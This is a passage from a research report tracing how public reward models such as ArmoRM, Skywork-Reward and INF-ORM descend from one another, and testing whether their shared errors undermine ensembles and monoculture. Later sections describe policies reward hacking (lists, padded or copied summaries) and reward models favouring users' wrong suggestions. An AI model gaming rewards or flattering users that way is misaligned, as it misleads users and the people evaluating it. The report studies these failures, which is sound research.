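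Leading models scored about 20 points lower on the second version of the benchmark than on the first. ArmoRM fell from 90.4 to 66.5, and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 fell from 93.1 to 71.8. Part of the drop comes from the new format, which requires a model to win three comparisons instead of one. A model that wins 93% of single comparisons would win three in a row about 80% of the time ($0.93^3 \approx 0.80$) if the comparisons were independent. Harder prompts presumably explain much of the rest, and tuning to the old test may also contribute. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions agreed more closely for reward models they had trained themselves than for other developers' models. They saw this as a possible sign that those developers had fitted their models to the first version.

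Skywork stayed in first place on the new prompts, where its standard V2 Llama model scored 84.1. *Skill-RM* (June 2026) still used that model as a main baseline and beat it by only 0.9 points, using a general chat model with more than three times as many parameters.

Malik and colleagues also tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models do in best-of-n sampling, where the reward model picks the best of several answers. They generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks and had 113 reward models choose among them. A reward model's score had a correlation of 0.87 with the accuracy of its picks. Using the leaderboard to choose a reward model for best-of-n is therefore reasonable, though the correlation was weaker for instruction following and for questions about obscure facts.

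Reinforcement learning gave a different result when 17 reward models were each used to train the same 8B Tülu 3 policy with PPO. The policy started with an average of 54.1 across nine benchmarks, and a DPO version trained on comparable data had reached 60.3. Very weak reward models did worse than DPO, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 brought the policy to about the same level, so beyond a modest threshold a better score made little difference.

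Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. They started from a different model than the policy did, such as Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of Tülu 3, even though both descend from the same Llama base model. Results were also worse when the reward model had trained on prompts unlike those in the PPO run. Changing the penalty for drifting from the policy's starting model did not eliminate the shortfall, and other reward-model benchmarks were no better at predicting it.

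A reward model can sometimes improve a policy even when the two models come from different companies. In Skywork's experiments, the V2 Llama reward model raised a Qwen2.5-7B policy's average score on four chat benchmarks from 40.0 to 52.3. Those benchmarks measure how well liked the answers are, while Malik and colleagues tested a broader mix of skills, which may explain some of the difference in results. The first-generation 8B model, version 0.2, which was heavily downloaded and had once topped RewardBench, was less dependable. It raised the Qwen policy to 45.9 but lowered a Llama 3.1 policy from 33.2 to 31.6.

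Reward models selected by benchmark can still produce widely different results. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct separately with three reward models chosen for their performance on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The trained model's Arena Hard score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with one, 80.7 with another and 69.8 with the third. The runs also used different prompts, so the reward models may not account for the whole spread.

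A developer can reduce the risk by testing a candidate on data that resembles the intended use. *CroCo* (2026), a study of multilingual preference tuning, reports how its Skywork model performed on a version of RewardBench translated into 23 languages. Malik and colleagues go further, advising developers to train their own base model with a leading model's data and method instead of downloading its checkpoint. Developers who do this lose much of the saving that makes public reward models attractive. They also need the training data, which Skywork had not released for its leading model when Wang looked for it in July 2025.

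## Which reward models are built from other public reward models?

Several teams have trained new reward models on a leading model's training data, and others have started from its weights. Leaderboards list these models separately, so developers seem to have more choice than they do. In July 2025, Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench were built directly or indirectly on a first-generation Skywork model, or were trained on very similar data. They concluded that open reward models and preference datasets had made little progress since September 2024.

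A reward model can inherit from an older one through weights or data. Its developers may continue training from the older checkpoint, or average the weights of several reward models (merging). They may also train an ordinary chat model on preference pairs that an older reward model selected or scored. Some entries on the model hub are plain copies. The sample code for *FsfairX LLaMA3 RM clone*, for example, still loads the original FsfairX checkpoint.

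### ArmoRM's weights come from FsfairX

ArmoRM consists almost entirely of FsfairX. Its developers froze the older model's network and trained only two additions, a layer that predicts 19 attributes and a gating network. These additions have about 6.4 million weights, less than 0.1% of the total, based on the dimensions in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. The developers trained the layer on a CPU and the gating network on a single GPU.

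That paper describes the starting point only as a Bradley-Terry model based on Llama 3 8B. Its RewardBench scores identify it as FsfairX, which is listed with exactly the same scores in every section on a copy of the RLHFlow project page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

Because the network is frozen, ArmoRM uses the same internal representation of an answer as FsfairX, so it can hardly tell apart two answers that FsfairX represents almost identically. But ArmoRM's new layers can use that representation differently. ArmoRM scored higher than FsfairX on RewardBench's Chat Hard section (76.8 vs. 65.1) and its Reasoning section (97.3 vs. 86.4).

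The developers also used the new layers to remove an unwanted preference. Most of the predicted attributes rose with predicted verbosity, so they subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each one:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

They chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the adjusted attribute was uncorrelated with verbosity on the UltraFeedback dataset. This correction works on average for answers like those in UltraFeedback, but it may be too weak or too strong for answers that a policy writes during training.

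ArmoRM scored higher than FsfairX on RewardBench, but its average on the six other benchmarks that Liu and colleagues ran was lower, at 63.5 compared with 64.6.

### Skywork's data carries ArmoRM's judgements

Skywork's first reward models started from ordinary Llama and Gemma chat models, so they inherited no weights from ArmoRM, but their training data depended on it. Of the 81,973 preference pairs that Liu and colleagues list, 59,539 (73%) came from the Magpie datasets, and ArmoRM had both labelled and filtered those pairs. Most of the prompts that overlapped with RewardBench also came from them.

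The team used a different reward model to filter another 6,709 pairs, which were about safety. Training on all the adversarial safety examples reduced general performance by more than it improved safety, so they kept only the examples that an earlier version of their own model already judged correctly. This kind of filter can remove bad labels, but it also removes correctly labeled examples that the earlier model got wrong, which might have been the most useful for training. In total, the team used reward models to select 81% of the dataset.

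The team's correction for ArmoRM's bias towards the 8B Llama model left only 42 of that model's roughly 98,000 pairs in the selection. The correction changed which pairs the team kept, but not the order of the answers within any pair, so it did not fix any wrong labels.

Even so, Skywork's models avoided some of ArmoRM's weaknesses. Magpie pairs labelled by ArmoRM made up about 93% of the data before filtering, yet a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on all of the data scored 84.5 on Chat Hard, well above ArmoRM's 76.8. This is possibly because ArmoRM labelled only the best and worst of five answers, which are easier to rank than RewardBench's deliberately misleading pairs. The newer base model and the data from other sources may also have helped. Filtering the data raised the overall RewardBench score from 91.8 to 92.5.

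The comparison shows that a reward model trained on another's labels can be more accurate than the model that produced them. It doesn't show whether the trained model would also pick up a consistent preference, such as one for a certain tone. A direct test would relabel the Magpie pairs with an unrelated reward model, retrain Skywork's model, and compare the two versions' mistakes.

### Models built on Skywork

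*AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) describes URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B as Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B with a new output layer that predicts several attributes of a response and the uncertainty of each prediction. URM's developers trained this layer on NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 ratings, then used Skywork's preference pairs to learn how to combine the attributes.

The extra training weakened the preference for elaborate answers that URM inherited from its parent, but didn't make it more accurate overall. Miao and colleagues tested both models on RM-Bench, which pairs correct and incorrect answers written in different styles. When the incorrect answer was more elaborate, URM was right 53.0% of the time and its parent 46.6%. When the correct answer was more elaborate, URM was right 84.0% of the time and its parent 89.0%. URM scored 70.0 overall and its parent 70.1.

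Further training can also make a reward model worse. Liu and colleagues list the QRM models among those built on Skywork's models. QRM-Gemma-2-27B scored slightly higher on RewardBench than either version of Skywork's 27B model, but it averaged 60.1 on the six other benchmarks, compared with 66.6 and 67.4 for the Skywork versions. Liu and colleagues also compare these models with LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which they describe as another variant of Gemma 2. That description identifies its underlying chat model, but not whether its developers started from Skywork's weights or Google's.

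INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B used Skywork's data without its weights. Its model card, *INF Outcome Reward Model* (Yang, Qu and Tan, 2024), describes how the developers took the cleaned version of Skywork's dataset and had GPT-4o grade how much better each chosen answer was. A grade of 1 meant slightly better, 2 better and 3 much better. The loss then multiplied each pair's usual Bradley-Terry term by its grade $d$ and a constant $\alpha$:

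$$-\alpha\, d \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Changing the grades from 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 3 and 10 improved the results. The scale had no grade for a pair in the wrong order, so if ArmoRM had picked the worse answer, GPT-4o could only give the pair the lowest grade, 1. The pair would then count a tenth as much as a pair graded 10, but would still train the model in the wrong direction.

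INF-ORM is strictly a sibling of Skywork's models, since both were trained on pairs that ArmoRM had labelled. The same is true of the 70B reward model that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released alongside RewardBench 2. That model was trained on Skywork's cleaned pairs and pairs from Tülu 3.

The GRM models are also related to other public reward models through their training data. Liu and colleagues list the GRM project among the users of Skywork's dataset. Miao and colleagues describe one GRM model, GRM-llama3-8B-distill, as a reward head trained on Llama 3 8B with Preference 700K, the same dataset used to train FsfairX.

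### Merging

INF-ORM's developers trained two models and averaged them weight by weight:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = w\,\theta_1 + (1-w)\,\theta_2$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the two sets of weights, and $w$ was 0.5. If a weight is 0.12 in one model and 0.18 in the other, it is 0.15 in the merged model. The merged model takes no more compute to run than one of the originals, whereas an ensemble has to score every answer with each of its members. The models must have the same architecture, and merging usually works only if they also started from the same weights. Networks trained separately from scratch can store the same feature in different places, so averaging their weights produces a model that doesn't work.

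The two original models scored 94.3 and 94.4 on RewardBench, and the model merged from them scored 95.1. The merged model beat both on Chat and Chat Hard, tied with the better one on Reasoning, and fell between them on Safety. These results cover only one merge on one benchmark and don't measure robustness.

Google DeepMind researchers made a broader case for merging in *WARM* (2024). They argued that averaged reward models are more reliable on unfamiliar answers and less sensitive to wrong labels than a single model. A simple calculation shows where such a benefit could come from and where it would stop. Suppose that the merged model's score is close to the average of the two originals' scores, and that each original's error has a shared part with variance $s^2$ and an independent part with variance $u^2$. The merged model's error then has variance

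$$s^2 + \frac{u^2}{2}$$

If the shared and independent parts of the variance are equal, merging two models removes a quarter of the total. Merging more models would further reduce the independent part but not the shared part. Any consistent preference that both INF models learned from ArmoRM's labels would be in the shared part, so merging them would probably not remove it.

INF-ORM merges two of the team's own models, so the merge added no dependence on another public reward model. Merging reward models from different families could cancel out more errors, but few families share the architecture and starting point that merging relies on.

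### The family on one leaderboard

The table shows each model's closest documented link to an older reward model.

| Reward model | Older reward model | What it inherited | What its developers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | FsfairX | Weights, kept frozen | Attribute layer and gating network |
| Skywork-Reward, first version | ArmoRM | Labels on 73% of its pairs | Pairs labelled by people and GPT-4 |
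| Skywork-Reward, version 0.2 | ArmoRM | Labels on 71% of its pairs | Removal of overlapping prompts |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Weights and data | HelpSteer2 ratings, uncertainty estimates |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B, QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Skywork-Reward | Weights | Changes to the model's design |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | ArmoRM, through Skywork's data | Labels | GPT-4o's grades, merging |
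| Ai2's 70B model | ArmoRM, through Skywork's data | Labels | Tülu 3 pairs |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | ArmoRM, through Skywork's data | Starting dataset | Human checks and millions of other pairs |

The INF-ORM model card also lists RewardBench's top ten as of December 2024. INF-ORM was first, Skywork's own models were second, fourth, seventh and eighth, QRM-Llama3.1-8B was ninth, and URM was tenth. Seven of the ten therefore trace back to ArmoRM, and through it to FsfairX, though neither was still in the top ten.

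NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, in third place, has a different lineage, but its training data overlaps with Skywork's. NVIDIA cites its own HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 datasets in the model's documentation, and HelpSteer2 also supplied 9% of the pairs in Skywork's first dataset.

The count of seven excludes the other two entries, TextEval-Llama3.1-70B and MetaMetrics-RM-v1.0. It may be slightly too low, because Liu and colleagues cite the MetaMetrics team's work among projects that had adopted Skywork's data.

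### How much reaches the newest generation

Apertus and Rufus-Air used Skywork-Reward-V2, whose link to ArmoRM is weaker. Liu and colleagues started with the cleaned first-generation dataset, had people verify some pairs under a strict protocol, and used language models to label others. They trained a reward model on the result, looked for human-verified pairs it got wrong, and collected similar pairs to relabel. They did this eight times and accumulated about a million pairs.

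They then checked the labels on tens of millions of pairs from public datasets. If a pair's existing label matched their best reward model's preference, they could keep the pair without relabelling it. If it didn't match, language models chose the label, guided by similar examples that people had labelled. This process can correct many old mistakes, but it can miss an error that the public label and the reward model share. A second filter used a reward model trained only on human-verified pairs as a more independent check.

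The original 80,000 pairs are about 0.3% of the 26 million in the final dataset. Their influence can't be calculated from that share alone and could be larger, because they shaped the first reward model and therefore which pairs the team collected next.

The earlier concentration estimates counted ArmoRM and Skywork as separate families. Counting these related families as one raises the Herfindahl index for the six outside links from 0.28 to 0.39, equivalent to 2.6 equally used families instead of 3.6. The 0.39 figure is an upper estimate because V2's weak link counts as much as a direct one.

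The change is much larger for downloads. Skywork's 8B model, ArmoRM and INF-ORM, three of the five reward models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez examined, belong to this family. Together they had 99% of the five models' downloads, so grouping them raises the index from 0.53 to 0.98.

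## Do the leading reward models make the same mistakes?

The family relationships matter for safety mainly if related reward models misjudge the same answers. If they do, a team using one to check another will catch few of its mistakes, and switching between them will make little difference.

### Measuring shared errors

Two models have correlated errors if a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other more likely on the same item. If each is wrong on a share $p$ of items, the probability that both are wrong is

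$$p^2 + \phi\,p(1-p)$$

Here $\phi$ is the ordinary correlation coefficient, with each error counted as 1 and each correct judgement as 0. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 for models that fail on exactly the same items.

If two reward models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong on $0.1^2 = 1\%$ of items. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong on $0.01 + 0.6 \times 0.09 = 6.4\%$. The second model is then right on only 36% of the items the first gets wrong, compared with 90% when errors are independent.

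Simple agreement rates understate the difference between independent and correlated errors, because most of the agreement comes from items that both models get right. The two models would agree on 82% of items if their errors were independent and 93% if they were correlated.

A related formula gives the number of independent votes that a panel of $k$ models is worth:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\phi}$$

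At a correlation of 0.6, two models are worth 1.25 votes, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.67.

Faults in a test can look like shared errors. If 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, two perfect models will both "fail" on that 5%, with a correlation of 1. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to label *RMB*, a reward-model benchmark, and found that GPT-4's labels agreed with human annotators on 75.4% of a sample of helpfulness pairs. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found a similar problem with prompts. The five public reward models they tested all scored between 42% and 59% at choosing the more pleasant of two situations, where guessing would score 50%. When the prompt explicitly asked for a pleasant situation, all five scored between 69% and 79%.

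### Evidence from individual test items

The clearest measurements come from general chat models acting as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 RewardBench items. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.44, so the nine judges were worth about two independent votes. Their majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge. In a simulation where the judges kept the same error patterns but voted independently, the majority was right 99.5% of the time.

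Hard questions only partly explain these shared mistakes. Kohli also tested the judges on how one sentence relates to another, using items that 100 people had labelled. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, though independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, the average correlation between judges' errors fell from 0.39 to 0.06.

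Most trained reward models start as chat models, though they could behave differently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture. The models at the top of a reward-model leaderboard are accurate, and many share a base. Ahrabian and colleagues report that in December 2024, at least half of RewardBench's top 30 were built on Llama 3 models.

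A measurement database at Stanford has the data needed to test directly whether reward models make the same mistakes. It holds item-level results for 188 systems on the 1,824 items of RewardBench 2, the benchmark from Malik and colleagues, but doesn't include a correlation analysis. Researchers could calculate $\phi$ for each of the 17,578 pairs of systems, then compare pairs that share a base model, training data, both or neither. Even a model that scores 84% would have about 290 errors to compare. The 0.6 used above is an illustration, not an estimate for reward models.

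### Which biases do they share?

Studies of bias give indirect evidence. Two models with the same bias will tend to misjudge the same kinds of answers, though not necessarily the same items.

*One Bias After Another* tested three Skywork-Reward-V2 models built on different base models, an 8B Llama reward model from Ai2, and an older DeBERTa model. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it expressed doubt. When only the correct answer expressed doubt, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

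All five were also prone to sycophancy, meaning they sided with the user. The researchers took questions that each model had gotten right and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then preferred the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

The models differed in whether they favoured long or short answers. The researchers lengthened correct answers to maths problems from about 170 words to about 480 and paired them with incorrect answers. The DeBERTa model chose the correct answer more often when it was long, while several newer models chose it less often. Developers had curated the newer models' data to remove the preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected.

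Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that reward models also share some social biases and differ on others. Given a sentence that fits a gender stereotype and one that contradicts it, the five main models they tested chose the stereotype in 52% to 67% of pairs. But when two sentences differed only in the gender of their pronouns, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 chose the male version about 73% of the time and Eurus-RM-7B chose the female version about 65% of the time. ArmoRM and INF-ORM had no clear preference. The result depends on the prompt. An explicit instruction to complete the text more than halved Skywork's preference for the male version, measured in log-odds.

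The table includes results from a larger group of 16 reward models that they tested.

| Tendency | Models tested | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers confident wrong answers to hedged ones | 5 | All five |
| Sides with a user's wrong suggestion | 5 | All five, to different degrees |
| Favours long answers | 5 | Mixed; several newer models penalize length |
| Prefers gender stereotypes | 16 | 12 do, none prefers the opposite |
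| Prefers racial stereotypes | 16 | Seven do, seven prefer the opposite |
| Prefers male or female pronouns | 16 | Six male, four female, six unclear |

### Base model or preference data?

Reward models could share errors because they have the same base model or were trained on the same preference data. Zhou and colleagues list UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and HH-RLHF as common training datasets, and Ahrabian and colleagues add Magpie. Several of the leading models were trained on HelpSteer2 data, and several on Magpie data. Researchers can separate the two causes by training different base models on the same data, or the same base model on different data.

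*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* takes the first approach. The researchers began with ten leading public models, some based on Llama and others on Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. They then compared the ranks of 263 words that experts had classified as relating to agency, such as "success", or to communion, such as "love".

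Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed with prompts for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, the Gemma-based models' ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models' top ten included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

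An earlier study of the same ten models attributed 27% of the variance in their token-rank differences to the base model. One developer had trained two of the models on the same preference data. The Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom".

To see how long the difference lasts, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B as reward models with identical data and settings. With Skywork's 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed early in training, levelled off about a third of the way through and never closed. They then used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset, Unified Feedback. More data narrowed the gap, but largely closing it took roughly 100,000 pairs. A Qwen-based model still differed from both of the others after 100,000 pairs.

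The same difference appeared in the original Llama and Gemma models before any chat training, so the preference labels did not create it. However, the question of what the greatest thing ever is has no correct answer, so these experiments show inherited preferences rather than errors. They also rely mainly on one-word answers, and a policy trained to write full answers might pick up less of the difference, or a different form of it.

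The models in *One Bias After Another* allow a rougher comparison, because two share a training pipeline and two share a base:

| Reward model | Sides with a user's wrong suggestion | Correlation between preferred confidence and correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 0.35 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 24% | 0.18 |
| Ai2, Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 0.27 |

The last column shows how well a model's preferred confidence label for an answer (low, medium or high) predicts whether the model gets the question right. The two Skywork models have similar sycophancy results, which suggests that the training data or method is responsible. For confidence, the base model may matter more, since the Skywork Llama model is closer to Ai2's Llama model than to Skywork's Qwen model. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it covers only three models and each was tested for sycophancy on a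 different set of questions.

Reward models that share preference labels do not always share biases. ArmoRM labelled most of the pairs used to train Skywork's first models. Skywork's 8B model strongly preferred male pronouns, but ArmoRM had no clear preference. INF-ORM's developers also used Skywork's pairs, and their model had no clear preference either. Ghazaryan and Dönmez concluded that this bias depends largely on the individual training run. They also found that a reward model's base-model family predicted racial and religious stereotypes better than its RewardBench score did. Models from the same family often share training data too, so this finding does not isolate the base model's effect.

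Reward models trained on the same data can also differ greatly in accuracy. Ahrabian and colleagues trained 40 chat models as reward models on HelpSteer2 data, and the best ones beat Llama 3 models of similar size by 3% to 14%. In Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, Skywork's first 8B Llama model chose the better answer in 78.1% of helpfulness pairs, while its 27B Gemma model, trained on the same data, did so in only 65.3%. So the Llama model was right and the Gemma model wrong on at least 12.8% of these pairs, though their other errors could still overlap heavily.

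### Does averaging several reward models help?

The usual remedy is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models. As with merging, averaging reduces independent errors but not shared ones. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the general formula. If $J$ models have score errors with equal variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$, the error in their average score has variance

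$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

The first term shrinks as the ensemble grows, but the second approaches $\rho$. Because $\rho$ is the correlation between errors in the scores, it will generally differ from $\phi$, which is based on whether choices are right or wrong.

| Correlation of score errors | Variance left with 2 models | With 5 models | With unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|
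| 0 | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 44% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 68% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 92% | 90% |

When the errors of two reward models have a correlation of 0.6, adding the second model lowers the standard deviation of the error by only about 11%. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning favour answers with large positive errors, so a policy can still exploit the remaining error.

#### Different pretraining or different fine-tuning

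Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested what makes an ensemble of reward models diverse. They pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model into a reward model five times per task, again changing only the seed. The 25 reward models for each task and size had almost identical accuracy on ordinary test data.

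The models often disagreed about which of many answers was best. Given 64 summaries of the same post, two of the largest reward models picked the same one 43% of the time if they had the same pretraining and 26% of the time if they didn't.

Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models and used each ensemble's average score to pick the best of n answers. The table shows how often the chosen answer beat one from the policy without this selection, for the largest of the three model sizes.

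| Reward model | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant answers, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five models with the same pretraining | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five models with different pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The judge was a bigger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data, so it could share the ensembles' errors. PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on that data, also rated the ensembles above single models. In its ratings, ensembles whose members had different pretraining again did better on summaries, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on assistant answers.

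Even the more diverse ensembles failed to stop several kinds of reward hacking, where a policy earns high scores without giving better answers. After reinforcement learning, about half of the assistant's answers were in list format, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policies had moved so far from the training data that all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

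An ensemble of public reward models might do better or worse than the T5 ensembles. Llama and Gemma differ in far more than a random seed, which should make their errors more varied. But the T5 models for each task were all trained on the same human preferences, and some public reward models also share much of their preference data.

#### When a second public model adds little

Afrin and Shihab tested panels of existing evaluators from three model families. A panel of four was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent evaluators. However, they identified errors by comparing the panel's judgments with those of another learned model, and that model's mistakes would make the panel's errors look more correlated than they were.

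They also used five evaluators to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems, where correctness could be checked exactly. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single evaluator, a difference that could be due to chance. A perfect selector would have reached 36.7%, so the ensemble missed most of the available improvement. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average. The small model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems on a typical attempt, so the results may not carry over to stronger models.

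A second public model is unlikely to offer much protection against a bias that nearly all reward models share, such as the preference for confident answers. It is more likely to help with other biases if it has a different base model and different training data. For example, InternLM2-7B-Reward favors female pronouns, so averaging its scores with those of Skywork's 8B model could offset some of the Skywork model's preference for male ones. But the second model also adds its own errors. In one test, InternLM2 scored an irrelevant sentence above a coherent but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs, while the other four models did so in only 5% to 13%. This tendency largely disappeared with a different prompt.

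The team also has to put the scores on a common scale, or the model with the widest range of scores could determine nearly every choice. Taking the lowest or median score also causes a problem, because under Bradley-Terry training all of a model's scores for a prompt can be shifted by an arbitrary constant. Eisenstein and colleagues added a training penalty that kept scores near zero. A team using finished checkpoints could instead subtract each model's average score over the candidate answers.

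When the reward models in an ensemble disagree about an answer, some teams send it to people for review. This can catch errors that only one model makes. Afrin and Shihab proved that it cannot reveal errors common to all of them, because if every model overrates an answer by the same amount, the scores are identical to those of an answer that really is that much better. Detecting such an error takes outside evidence, such as human ratings or a known correct answer.

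## Do chat models that share a reward model fail on the same inputs?

A fault in a widely used reward model could make several developers' chat models fail on the same prompts, but nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. The theory of algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same model or component, explains why it might happen, and experiments on other kinds of systems give a rough idea of what to expect.

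### How a better ranking can leave everyone worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm. The human evaluators make independent errors. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

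The argument runs as follows:

1. Whatever the other firm does, a firm hires better people on average with the algorithm, so both firms adopt it.
2. The firm that hires second must now take the second name on the list that the first firm used. If the list is wrong, it is wrong for both.
3. With its own evaluator, the second firm would have a fresh opinion. If the two rankings had different names at the top, it could hire its own first choice, who is better on average than its second.
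4. If the algorithm is only slightly more accurate, the lost independence outweighs the gain, and both firms would have done better with human evaluators.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that such an algorithm exists for any level of human accuracy, under two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the top candidate, a ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. A firm must also do better when its competitor's ranking is less accurate.

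Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. In the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings, each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. With a factor of 0.5, the humans put the best candidate first 57% of the time. With a factor of 0.46, the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

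| | Other firm uses a human | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whichever option the other firm chooses, but if both use it they get 1.236 each, less than the 1.241 they would get if each used a separate human.

The loss in this example is only about 0.5%, and later work suggests that small losses are typical. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a closely related model and concludes that monoculture is "not that bad". *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) adds that a shared algorithm can be at least as accurate as several separate ones if it averages their estimates, because every decision then uses all the available information, whereas a firm with its own algorithm uses only a small part.

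The hiring result doesn't apply directly to chat models, because a candidate can take only one job but any number of chat models can give the same good answer. As *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024) notes, theoretical work on monoculture has mostly dealt with prediction and allocation, not generated text. In both settings, though, a person who tries several systems may get the same failure from all of them.

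### Measuring failure by every system at once

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call it a systemic failure when every system a person deals with fails them. An example is a job applicant whom every employer's software rejects. Their measure of outcome homogenization compares how often this happens with how often it would happen if the systems failed independently:

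$$H = \frac{\Pr(\text{all } k \text{ systems fail the same person})}{\prod_{i=1}^{k} \Pr(\text{system } i \text{ fails})}$$

Suppose three systems each fail 10% of people. If their failures were independent, all three would fail the same person $0.1^3 = 0.1\%$ of the time. If this kind of systemic failure actually happens 4% of the time, the ratio of the observed rate to the expected rate is 40. A ratio of 1 means systemic failures are no more common than chance would produce.

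The highest possible ratio depends on the failure rate. If three systems each fail 10% of people, the share of people whom all three fail can't exceed 10%. That share would be 0.1% if the failures were independent, so the ratio can't exceed 100. At a failure rate of 30%, the maximum is about 11. It is therefore safest to compare ratios between groups of systems with similar failure rates.

### Does sharing a component raise the ratio?

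Bommasani and colleagues proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which predicts more systemic failures when systems share components such as training data or a base model. They first tested it with data on loans, employment, income and health insurance. In one condition, they trained the models for different tasks on records of the same people. In the other, they trained each model on its own random sample of the same size from the same source.

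Sharing the records generally raised the ratio across three datasets and four types of model, with some exceptions. The error rates were nearly identical, so evaluating each model's accuracy would have missed the difference. The difference shrank as the samples grew. The ratio was also higher for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compares only group averages could miss people whom every system fails.

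The results for shared foundation models, large pretrained models that developers adapt to many tasks, were mixed. Bommasani and colleagues trained models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Models trained from scratch had a higher ratio than models built on CLIP, a shared image model, contrary to the hypothesis. The researchers suspect that CLIP's much broader training data kept the models built on it from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs.

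For both images and text, training only a new output layer on the frozen foundation model gave a higher ratio than fine-tuning all of its weights. But a text method that left 99.92% of the weights unchanged gave about the same ratio as full fine-tuning, so the number of shared weights is a poor guide to the number of shared failures.

### What counts as a failure for a chat model?

For reward models, the shared component is the checkpoint or a dataset it labelled. The decision-makers are the developers who use it, each with their own chat model. Prompts replace people, and a failure is an answer that an outside check finds wrong or harmful, such as one that agrees with a user's false claim. The shared reward model can't be that check, because it would give high scores to the answers it wrongly prefers.

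The analogy fits best-of-n reranking most closely, because the reward model picks the answer the user sees. Its influence is less direct in training, where it can only favour answers that the policy already produces, and policies differ in their base models, fine-tuning data and prompts. When two teams train on the same ArmoRM-labelled pairs, their setup resembles the shared-data condition in Bommasani and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments didn't cover teams that use ArmoRM to label answers to different prompts, and so share its preferences but not their training data.

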